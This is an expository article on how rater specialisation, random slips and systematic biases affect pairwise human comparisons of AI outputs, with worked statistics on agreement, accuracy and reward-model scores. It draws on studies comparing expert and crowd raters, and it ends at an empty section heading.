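# Rater specialisation and noise in pairwise human evaluation of AI outputs

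## Pairwise comparisons and the errors in them

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and says which is better. AI developers rely heavily on this method because much of what their systems produce, such as essays, pictures and advice, has no answer key that a program could use to mark it. The people who make the comparisons, called raters, judge some things better than others. A programmer may see at once which of two functions contains a bug but have no idea which of two sauce recipes will split. This unevenness, called rater specialisation, matters because developers use the raters' choices to rank and train AI systems. How much damage it does depends on what kind of errors the choices contain, and on whether they should be called errors at all.

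### From two outputs to a score

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two outputs that answer the same prompt, or request, and picks one. The outputs come from two AI systems or from one system under two settings, and the recorded choice is called a label. Many studies also let the rater call a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a typical set-up. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and a language model answered each query twice, once with access to stored facts about the participant and once without. The participant saw both answers side by side and chose among five options that ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". After excluding incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour, the researchers had 821 labels from 87 people, and 148 of those labels were ties.

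The simplest way to combine labels is a win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system wins. But a win rate depends on the opponents, as Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer point out in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), and nobody can afford to compare everything with everything. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 whose first use was to rank competitors in sport. It gives every item a positive score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

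P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose raters compare systems A and B 90 times and A wins 60, and then compare B and C 90 times and B wins 60. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula gives A a 4/5 chance of winning. If raters instead compare B and C 900 times and B wins 600, B is no better than before and its score stays at 2, but its overall win rate rises from 50% to 64%, almost level with A's 67%.

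Public leaderboards use such scores. Aczel and colleagues name Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models, and the CLIC challenge, which ranks image compression methods. Developers also use the labels to train reward models, programs that score outputs so that another system can be trained to produce high-scoring ones. For reward models, the formula is usually written in logarithmic form. The chance that the first output wins is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r is the logarithm of the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A lead of 0.69, the logarithm of 2, again means a two-thirds chance of winning. Training raises the reward of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, so a label that names the wrong winner raises the reward of the worse output relative to the better one.

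Researchers also use human comparisons to check automatic judges, which are AI models prompted to do the comparing in place of people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students supplied 419 pairwise judgements, and the automatic judge matched the human majority in 90.14% of cases. Such a check treats the human labels as correct, so errors in them raise or lower the judge's score without anyone noticing. The plain Bradley–Terry model likewise treats all comparisons as equally reliable, whoever made them, although some extensions also estimate each rater's quality.

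### Why raters disagree

When two raters disagree about a pair, the data show one vote for each output but not why the raters disagreed. One rater may have made a mistake, or may have a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. The raters may also want different things, in which case each may have chosen correctly by their own standards.

Slips, or random errors, show up when the same person rates the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses reward models. One rater had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that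 annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some apparent disagreement between raters therefore comes from individual raters being inconsistent. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), different raters' scores for images correlated at 0.673, while one person's scores correlated at only 0.788 with their own scores five months later. Independent slips tend to cancel out as more raters vote, provided that each rater is right more often than not.

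A rater's systematic bias is harder to remove than random noise. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers score the emoji summaries that eight language models wrote for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings on a five-point scale. One rater's score rose by about 0.33 points for each extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third showed no clear preference for length. Dropping one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that three raters could not reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8 however many sentences they scored, but 27 raters could reach it with the same 290 sentences.

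These were ratings of single items. The three raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Pairwise comparison removes such differences in generosity, because a generous rater is equally generous to both items in a pair, but it does not reduce a rater's preference for longer outputs.

Differences in what people want may be the most common source of disagreement between raters, at least for chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of paired responses. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The researchers went through samples by hand and linked over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, format, technical level or a prompt that allowed two readings. Mistakes in the responses, which one rater might miss or forgive, played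 a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares are not exact measurements of taste.

The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, and a difference in length between two responses does not prove that a rater chose between them because of a stable preference about length. The finding still matters in practice because the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained with the Bradley–Terry formula scored one response above the other by about as much on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

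Whether a rater's habit is a bias or a preference depends on the question asked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two strongest predictors of a participant's choice were how many more headings one answer had and how much longer it was. Participants were asked which answer they would prefer to receive, so a liking for headings was a preference. If they had been asked which answer got its facts right, the same liking would have produced errors. The distinction is less clear for criteria such as "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. If a rater always reads it in the same unintended way, repeating questions will not reveal the misreading, because the rater's answers will be consistent.

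Calling disagreement between raters "noise" assumes that each item has a true label. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that obscures that label. The flip rate, the share of labels that give the wrong winner, also requires a true label. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale from those with one correct answer to those where answers can reasonably differ. The number of times a name appears in a document has one correct answer. Guidelines can settle most, but not all, questions about what an image shows. People judge whether a remark is sexist from their own beliefs and experience, so a spread of answers is the correct result.

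Pairwise comparisons of AI outputs range from questions with a right answer, such as which of two programs runs without crashing, to questions that may have none, such as which of two poems is better. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the assumption is safest when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. It is weak for contested values. It is also weak for the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100, but for a different reason, which is that the rater probably had no preference to misreport. Real data mix these cases. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) argues for methods that remove careless labels but keep the disagreements that follow from raters' backgrounds.

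### Agreement and accuracy

There is usually no answer key, so researchers measure agreement between raters instead. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and it depends heavily on how researchers treat ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two human annotators gave the same label on 44.0% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 10.0%. On the other 46.0%, only one of them called a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues in which human agreement was about 0.63 with ties and 0.81 without.

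Raw agreement also flatters raters, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, where chance is the agreement expected if each rater used each label as often as before but at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If both raters pick the left-hand output half the time, chance is 0.5, and raw agreement of 0.78 gives a κ of 0.56. If both pick it 80% of the time, chance rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same raw agreement gives a κ of 0.31. The automatic judges in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had mean raw agreement of 78% and a Fleiss's κ (the version for more than two raters) of 0.39. Krippendorff's α makes a similar correction and can be used when raters have not all seen the same items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who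 compared arguments for persuasiveness agreed on 56.0% of pairs, giving an α of 0.118.

Getting from agreement to accuracy takes further assumptions. Let every pair have one right answer, rule out ties, and let two raters each be right with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², because with two options there is only one way to be wrong. So

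agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two raters who each have an accuracy of 0.9 agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 of pairs. Two raters with an accuracy of 0.65 agree on 0.4225 + 0.1225 = 0.545, not much more than the 0.5 expected from coin flips. A specialist at 0.9 and a lay rater at 0.65 agree on 0.62. If two raters are equally accurate and do better than chance, their accuracy is p = ½(1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)), so a researcher can apparently calculate accuracy from agreement without an answer key.

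That inference fails when raters tend to make errors on the same pairs, because this raises their agreement without raising their accuracy. Two raters with an accuracy of 0.65 whose errors correlate at about 0.6 agree on 82% of pairs, the same rate as two independent raters with an accuracy of 0.9. Two people who always choose the longer output agree every time, however often the longer output is worse. Specialisation can cause such shared errors, since raters with the same gap in their knowledge are likely to miss the same mistake when it is fluently written.

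Uneven difficulty also distorts the result, though less. If accuracy is 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.65 on the other half, agreement averages 0.68 and the formula returns an accuracy of 0.80, when the true average is 0.775. The formula also returns an accuracy when no right answer exists. It converts the 56.0% agreement on persuasiveness into an "accuracy" of 0.67, although those comparisons may have no correct answer. Researchers can also raise agreement in ways that make the results less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence in which researchers pursued high agreement among coders and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

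### How steady the judgements are

Asking the same rater again avoids the problem of differing tastes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same queries and response pairs again three days after their first session, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The figure was 34 of 46 (73.9%) where they had first called a response "much better" and 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

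The sample is small, so a conventional 95% interval around the 68.0% runs from roughly 57% to 79%, before adjusting for several comparisons coming from one person. The gap between "much" and "slightly" could also be chance. The result is still sobering because these raters were well placed to judge. They compared answers to their own questions, chose the one they would rather receive, and saw pairs that the researchers had picked for substantial differences.

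The researchers then tested their reward model only on "much better" labels. It predicted 72.8% of choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest figure. A perfect predictor could exceed the retest figure, because both sessions contain slips and its predictions would not. If the slips are independent, the formula above implies that each label matches the rater's settled preference about 85% of the time, so a perfect predictor could score about 85%. This estimate is rough because participants could also switch to a tie.

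The main alternative to comparison is rating each item alone, and the two formats do not always pick the same winner. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), the argument with the higher individual score won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested which format is steadier, using Chinese paintings rather than AI outputs. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three categories of painting, scored the 50 works in their category from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of the same works on the same dimensions.

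The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely several rankings coincide, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Part of this difference could reflect the number of judgements, since each painting took part in about 24 comparisons per dimension and received a single score, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. They also converted each expert's scores into implied winners on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss's κ was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the implied ones. The experts had already seen every painting before they compared them, which may have helped. The comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings took 7.

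When shown the same pair twice, individual experts made the same choice between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the chatbot users. But the two showings could be as few as ten pairs apart, so some experts may have remembered their first choice. Agreement between experts was modest even in the better format, with a κ of 0.373 among specialists who judged only their own category.

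## Comparisons within a category and across categories

Judging is even harder when raters work outside their field. They may be unfamiliar with both outputs' fields or, in a cross-category comparison, know one field well and the other hardly at all.

### Sports videos and cooking shows

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) observed in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, a paper from Google Research, that labels are sometimes more accurate and more consistent between raters when the two items compared are from the same category than when they are from different ones. Their example is a system that ranks sports and cooking videos. If experts can choose which videos they rate, they will tend to choose videos in their own subject and rate them accurately. Pairs with one video of each kind may then get less accurate labels.

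The observation comes from experience, and neither the main text nor the appendix measures rater error on either kind of pair. The paper does give accuracies for within-category and cross-category pairs in several datasets, but these measure how often a trained model's ordering of a pair matches the label, treating the label as correct, so they aren't evidence for the observation. Two of the datasets had no raters, because the labels were law students' grades and local crime rates. Narasimhan and colleagues use the observation as a reason to set separate fairness requirements for the two kinds of pair. A music service, for instance, might aim to rank jazz as accurately as country but set no target for pairs that mix them.

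There is no measurement to support the observation, but a simple model of how raters make mistakes gives a reason to expect it. The model also shows when the observation should fail.

### A model of a specialist's mistakes

Suppose that every output has a true quality, and that a rater perceives this quality plus an error. The rater picks the output that seems better. The choice is wrong when the errors favour the worse output by more than the true gap in quality. If the errors on the two outputs are independent and normally distributed around zero, then

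accuracy = Φ(gap / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the gap grows from zero. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the formula in 1927. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry model follows from the same account of perception if the difference between the errors has a logistic distribution instead of a normal one.

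Specialisation can be modelled as a larger error outside the rater's field. In an invented example, the true gap is 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 inside the field and 1.5 outside it. For a pair from the rater's own field, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71, and accuracy is Φ(1.41) = 0.92. For a cross-category pair with one output in the field, the standard deviation rises to √(0.25 + 2.25) = 1.58 and accuracy falls to 0.74. When both outputs are outside the field, the standard deviation is 2.12 and accuracy is 0.68.

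| Pair and rater | Accuracy | Labels needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs in the rater's field | 0.92 | 3 |
| Same category, rater drawn at random from two kinds of specialist | 0.80 | 7 |
| One output in the rater's field, one outside | 0.74 | 11 |
| Both outputs outside the rater's field | 0.68 | 19 |

Random assignment reduces the within-category advantage from 18 percentage points to 6. Suppose that half the raters know sport, half know cooking, and each pair goes to whoever is free. A sports pair then reaches a sports specialist half the time and a cooking specialist half the time, so its average accuracy is (0.92 + 0.68)/2 = 0.80. Accuracy on a mixed pair is 0.74 with either kind of specialist. About two thirds of the original advantage therefore came from sending pairs to the right people. The sports and cooking example includes this matching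 because it assumes that experts choose what they rate.

The model reproduces the difference in consistency too. Two specialists agree on 86% of pairs from their own field, while two raters agree on only 61% of mixed pairs. When raters are assigned at random, two raters agree on 68% of within-category pairs.

The remaining 6 points depend on the size of the gap. With a gap of 3 instead of 1, random assignment gives an accuracy of 0.96 within a category and 0.97 across categories. Specialists are then almost always right about their own field, so their accuracy can't rise enough to offset the outsiders' mistakes. In this example the order reverses once the gap passes about 2.4. Cross-category labels are therefore not inherently less accurate. Their one firm disadvantage is that, with a gap of 1, no assignment rule can raise their accuracy to 0.92 unless it finds a rater who knows both fields.

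When raters are less accurate, majority voting needs many more labels to reach the same accuracy. With three independent labels at an accuracy of 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. At an accuracy of 0.65, three labels give only 0.718, and reaching 0.95 takes at least 29 labels, almost ten times as many. Even 29 will not be enough if the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

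Uneven accuracy also distorts the scores that developers fit to the labels. For the same true gap in quality, the Bradley–Terry model turns an accuracy of 0.92 into a reward lead of about 2.5, an accuracy of 0.74 into about 1.0, and an accuracy of 0.68 into about 0.8. An output from a category with noisy labels therefore appears only slightly better than its rival because the raters were less able to tell them apart. Sun and colleagues derive the model on the assumption that the difference in errors follows one distribution for every prompt and every answer, which does not hold when raters specialise.

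### Liking one category more than another

Raters can also favour a whole category. A sports fan may see every sports video as a little better than it is. This bias cancels out when both videos are about sport, but it favours the sports video when the other is about cooking.

Suppose the sports specialist in the example gives sports videos a bonus of 1, equal to the true gap in quality. On mixed pairs where the sports video is better, the bonus adds to its lead and accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.90. Where the cooking show is better, the bonus cancels its lead and accuracy drops to 0.50. The average is 0.70, only slightly below the 0.74 of an unbiased specialist, but about five in six mistakes now favour sport. Adding raters with the same bias does not help when the cooking show is better, because each rater is right half the time and so is their majority. A panel with equal numbers of cooking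 and sports fans does better, because their biases pull in opposite directions.

A rater's preference for sports videos is an error only when the developer wants to know which video is the better example of its kind. Whether a preference for headings in chatbot answers is an error also depends on what the developer wants to measure.

A related problem arises when nobody compares the two videos directly. In Narasimhan and colleagues' set-up, each item can have its own rating, and the higher rating determines the label for a pair. A cross-category label can then combine a sports expert's rating with a cooking expert's. If both experts use the scale in the same way, each rates with the small error of 0.5 and the label is right 92% of the time, which is better than either could do by comparing both videos alone.

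But experts from different fields may use the scale differently. Narasimhan and colleagues imagine jazz lovers who give every jazz recording four or five stars, and critics who rate classical recordings anywhere from one to five. Direct comparison removes such differences in generosity, but they return when different raters score each category separately. If one group's ratings are too high by 1, which is the size of the true gap, cross-category accuracy averages 0.75. This cancels nearly all the benefit of using two specialists.

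### Where cross-category pairs occur

Most preference data for language models contain few pairs that cross categories. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, in which a reward model learns from pairs of completions of the same prompt. If the prompt asks for a program, both completions are programs. Votes on chatbot leaderboards also compare two answers to one prompt, so the category varies from vote to vote, but the two answers in a vote nearly always share one.

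These data contain no information about how categories compare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that a developer could add ten points to the reward of every answer to one prompt without changing any predicted preference, because the predictions depend only on differences in reward. The reward model can learn which of two recipes is better, but the labels don't determine whether a good recipe should score higher than a mediocre program. This doesn't matter if the developer only uses the model to choose between answers to the same prompt.

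Ranking and recommendation systems do need to compare items across categories. In another example from Narasimhan and colleagues, a single search for restaurants returns two categories, French and Mexican, and the system has to put them in one order. A video site likewise has to decide whether a match report or a cooking lesson comes first on a user's page.

Cross-category pairs also appear when developers deliberately compare answers to different prompts. The rater sees two prompts, each with an answer, and decides which answer serves its own prompt better. Two research groups have proposed collecting labels this way, and one argues that these labels would be more accurate than ordinary ones.

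### Whether larger gaps make these pairs easier

Sun and colleagues start their argument from the fact that people find it easier to choose between a good answer and a bad one than between two similar answers. One model's answers to the same prompt are often similar. Answers to different prompts differ for the same reasons that answers to one prompt do, and also because some prompts get better answers on average, so random cross-prompt pairs have larger quality gaps on average.

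Sun and colleagues prove that the larger gaps in quality lead to labels that are at least as accurate on average. The proof assumes that quality among the answers to a prompt has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and that a rater's accuracy rises with the gap, steeply at first and then more slowly. In their worked example, accuracy on a pair is σ(β × gap), where β is the rater's ability, and the answers to a prompt vary in quality with variance v. Raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly when β²v is 1, 77.8% when it is 4, and 84.3% when it is 10. A developer can therefore raise accuracy by finding better raters or by finding pairs that differ more.

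Sun and colleagues ran experiments with six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt labels picked better answers than those trained on the same number of same-prompt labels. To find out why, they scored ten answers to each prompt and used the scores to choose pairs. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. When they paired the best answer with the worst, much of the cross-prompt advantage disappeared. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets contain many pairs of similar quality.

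An existing reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels for these pairs, with random errors whose frequency depended only on the gap. The simulated rater was therefore equally good at every subject, so the experiment could not detect any harm from specialisation. It supports the claim that larger gaps help when everything else stays the same.

Other things do not stay equal when raters are specialised. In the illustrative model above, the gap on a cross-category pair must be √5, or about 2.2, times as large to match the accuracy of a specialist working in their own field. If quality is normally distributed, this means that average quality must vary twice as much between prompts as quality varies among answers to one prompt. When raters are assigned at random, a cross-category gap of only 1.34 is enough to match the 0.80 accuracy they achieve on within-category pairs with a gap of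 1. The objection is therefore stronger where developers do not match raters to subjects than where specialists would otherwise judge their own field.

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 human comparisons through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with two raters on each. One dataset contained summaries of Reddit posts and the other chatbot answers to open-ended requests. To make the cross-prompt pairs, they randomly kept one answer per prompt and matched it with an answer to another prompt. Raters could also declare the two answers equal.

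Agreement between raters was lower on cross-prompt pairs in both datasets, falling from 69% to 62% for summaries and from 70.1% to 68.8% for chatbot answers. (The paper's text gives the cross-prompt average as 68%, but the figures in its table average 65.4%.) If the comparisons were spread evenly over the four conditions, the sampling error on each difference is about six points either way, so the fall for summaries is probably real, but the fall for chatbot answers could be due to chance.

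These results suggest that larger gaps alone do not ensure higher agreement. The chatbot requests came from the same collection of helpfulness prompts that Sun and colleagues used, and the random pairing was similar. If error depended only on the gap, agreement should have risen. Something about comparing across prompts seems to have made the task harder and offset the benefit of larger gaps.

Specialisation may not be the cause of the fall in agreement, however. All the summaries were of Reddit posts, so a cross-prompt pair there had two outputs of the same kind. Raters had to keep two posts in mind instead of one and judge how well each summary fitted its own post, and this extra work may explain the fall. Bansal and colleagues did not sort the pairs by subject or record what the raters knew, so their results cannot show how much accuracy a specialist loses on a mixed pair.

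Some cross-prompt pairs are easier to compare than others. In one pair, a user asked why a dog without fleas was scratching, and the chatbot suggested dry skin and a bath. Another user asked for a chilli recipe, and the chatbot replied that it had no experience of cooking. The rater preferred the advice about the dog. A rater can see without veterinary or cooking expertise that only the first reply attempts an answer. Bansal and colleagues, however, doubt that people can sensibly compare an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. A rater's choice there may depend more on the requests than on the quality of the answers, and the researchers suggest pairing only reasonably similar prompts.

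Raters called a tie in 29% of cross-prompt judgements when both answers had won their original same-prompt comparisons or both had lost them. When an earlier winner was compared with an earlier loser, raters preferred the earlier loser in 19% of judgements and called a tie in 28%. Such reversals need not be mistakes, since the earlier winner may have beaten a weak answer or the earlier loser may have lost to a strong one.

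Even labels with lower agreement can be useful for training. Bansal and colleagues trained a language model on equal numbers of same-prompt and cross-prompt labels. ChatGPT preferred its summaries to the dataset's reference summaries 71.9% of the time, 4.2 percentage points more than for a model trained by a standard method on the same number of same-prompt labels. ChatGPT also supplied the training labels, so the gain is weak evidence about human raters. But cross-prompt labels contain information about how answers to different prompts compare, which even accurate same-prompt labels lack.

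### One pool of raters, several topics

Most labels compare two answers to one prompt, so the more common problem is probably that some categories get better labels than others. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed figures in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected 5,651 comparisons of long, AI-written research reports. Both reports in a pair answered the same question, on a topic such as law, health or the arts. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair and had to pick a winner.

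Overall, Fleiss's κ was 0.428, and two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Agreement was highest on law and regulation (0.503), followed by science and technology (0.476). It was 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. The 95% interval for the overall κ is about ±0.016. A topic with 300 comparisons would have an interval of roughly ±0.07, so the difference between law and the arts is unlikely to be due to chance unless the arts sample was very small.

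The experts saw the reports in random order and could not call a tie, so chance agreement is close to one half. The κ of 0.503 for law then corresponds to agreement on 75% of pairs, and the κ of 0.348 for the arts to agreement on 67%. If every pair has a right answer and the experts err independently, individual accuracy is about 0.85 on law and 0.79 on the arts. After a majority vote of three, about 6% of the law labels and 11% of the arts labels would be wrong. A modest difference in κ can therefore mean nearly twice the error rate in the final labels.

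Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to subjectivity. Claims about regulations and technology are easier to verify, while people legitimately want different things from a report on art or daily life. This explanation fits the order of the topics. It would also make the flip rates above meaningless for the arts, because either output could reasonably win in many pairs. The modest agreement among the painting specialists, who all judged their own category, is consistent with this explanation too. Neither study independently measured how subjective each topic is, so the explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

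Pairs of similar quality could produce the same figures. Lv and colleagues kept only the best two reports for each question because they wanted pairs that were hard to tell apart. This must have lowered agreement on every topic, but it explains the differences between topics only if the two arts reports were typically closer in quality than the two law reports. They would not have to be much closer. In the perceived-quality model, accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.79 if the quality gap is about a fifth smaller, or if the error is about 28% larger and the gap is unchanged. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of gap to error, so one cannot tell from agreement figures alone whether the outputs were close or the judges were poor.

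The suitability of the raters is harder to assess. The experts held at least a master's degree and had shown that they could read long reports critically, but the recruitment rules did not require knowledge of particular topics. The researchers rotated experts across questions. Experts could flag a pair as outside their expertise, and someone else then judged it. This removes some bad matches, but it depends on experts recognising when they lack the relevant knowledge.

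Agreement was highest on law, which few people know well, and low on daily life, where almost everyone has experience. If lack of knowledge were the main cause of disagreement, agreement should have been lowest on technical topics, so unsuitable raters probably do not explain the order of the topics. But high agreement on law does not prove that the experts judged it accurately, since people who cannot check a legal argument may share the same mistakes.

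The researchers reviewed any batch of labels in which κ fell below 0.4, but κ is below that level for the arts and daily life as whole topics. On such topics, a review may remove real disagreement along with careless work.

Lv and colleagues also treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. Their best model matched 65.68% of the test labels, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. The limit is probably too low, because the test labels are majority votes, which are steadier than a single expert's vote. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect predictor would match about 92% of the test labels. The figure falls to 71% only if experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. Real data lie somewhere in between, so ambiguous pairs may explain less of the model's error than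 the paper concludes.

Subjectivity is the most plausible main reason for the order of the topics, though the closeness of the outputs may also contribute. A stronger test of the raters' effect would give the same pairs to people who know the subject and people who do not, so that only the raters differ.

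## Expert and non-expert raters on the same comparisons

A few studies have given the same outputs to specialists and to general raters. If the two groups' labels differ, specialists may agree more with one another, be right more often, or want something different from an output. Evidence for one of these possibilities is often weak evidence for the others.

### Crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref

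*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, reanalysed the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref, which cover answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, although the dataset's creators had assumed that raters within a group do not vary.

Each pool had two raters, so it had a clear majority only when they agreed. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where both pools were unanimous. The experts' label still differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs. The pools picked opposite winners on 9.2% of them, and on another 14.4% one pool called a tie while the other picked a winner.

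To use the remaining pairs, an analyst needs a rule for turning two conflicting votes into one label. Jha tried four.

| When a pool's two raters differ | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |

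Experts and non-experts pick opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on how the same votes are counted. If every split vote within a pool counts as a tie, only unanimous pools can pick a winner. The number of reversals then stays at about 265, but the total rises from 2,885 to 10,461 pairs, so the share falls from 9.2% to 2.5%.

Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because raters who agree with each other are probably looking at easier pairs. That is plausible, but rater mistakes could also inflate the figure. Both raters in a pool of two can make the same mistake, and unanimous mistakes become rarer as pools grow, so twenty experts and twenty crowdworkers might name opposite winners less often than two of each.

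Interchangeable raters could produce a reversal rate close to 9.2%, so that figure also does not show that expertise caused the disagreement. If all four raters are right 82% of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody calls a tie, two arbitrary pairs of raters will name opposite winners on about 9% of the items where both pairs are unanimous. A fairer test would regroup MultiPref's labels into two mixed pools, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and check whether reversals become rarer. Jha does not report that comparison.

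Jha's second dataset adds to this doubt. It comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and includes 292 items labelled both by the benchmark's own authors and by experts they recruited. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5% (95% interval roughly 5% to 12%). MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers reversed each other about as often, though the MT-Bench sample is small and the tasks were different. Since neither MT-Bench group was a crowd of lay people, a reversal rate of around 9% does not seem to require a gap in expertise.

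MultiPref's experts may also have known little about many of the pairs they judged. Jha describes them as screened domain experts but does not report how they were screened or whether, for example, chemistry questions went to chemists. Even within one field, "expert" can mean several things. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes raters who know a question's general area from those who wrote the question. If MultiPref's experts often worked outside their subjects, the dataset understates the difference a well-matched specialist would make.

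### Why the rankings stayed the same

The expert and non-expert pools disagreed on many pairs, but their labels produced the same ranking of the six models in both datasets. The rankings average over thousands of comparisons, so reversals that favour a model can cancel those that hurt it, and the model's score changes only to the extent that they don't cancel.

In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels shifted the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models adjacent in the ranking swap places when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and Jha estimates the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. The gaps between adjacent models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping but did not swap.

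Some of this movement would occur even if the pools were equivalent. If every model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, random disagreement at the rates in the table would move a win rate by about one point. The observed shifts are nearly twice as large, so the pools probably favour slightly different models. But a few prolific raters with strong habits could also cause shifts of this size.

Ranking errors are more likely on larger leaderboards. Jha imagines more models spread evenly over the same 20-point range. With six models, neighbours are 4.0 points apart, each neighbouring pair has just over a 6% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one model moves is 0.28. With ten models, the gap is 2.2 points and each pair has a chance of about 0.195 of swapping. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps is therefore 0.805⁹ = 0.14, and the chance that at least one model moves is 0.86.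 With twenty models, it is 0.9997.

Jha supports this extrapolation by resampling the real MultiPref pairs, which displaced at least one model 28.2% of the time, almost exactly what the formula gives for six models. This match offers limited support because the formula assumes evenly spaced models, unlike the real ones. With the real gaps, the same formula gives a chance of roughly 60%, and the chance for the whole leaderboard can't be lower than the 38% for its closest pair. The 0.86 for ten models is therefore a rough illustration. The chance does rise when more models are crowded into the same range, because the gaps get smaller, but most swaps would involve models that were nearly level.

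One of the tie rules, which preferred A, then a tie, then B, changed the positions of four models in the six-model ranking. The opposite rule did not change the ranking, and labels for B outnumber labels for A by 1.78 to 1 in this dataset, so Jha attributes the change to that imbalance and not to the raters' expertise.

A stable ranking gives little reassurance to a developer training a reward model, because training uses each label separately. Jha did not test the effect on reward models, but did test the use of individual labels to check automatic judges.

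### Automatic judges and the crowd

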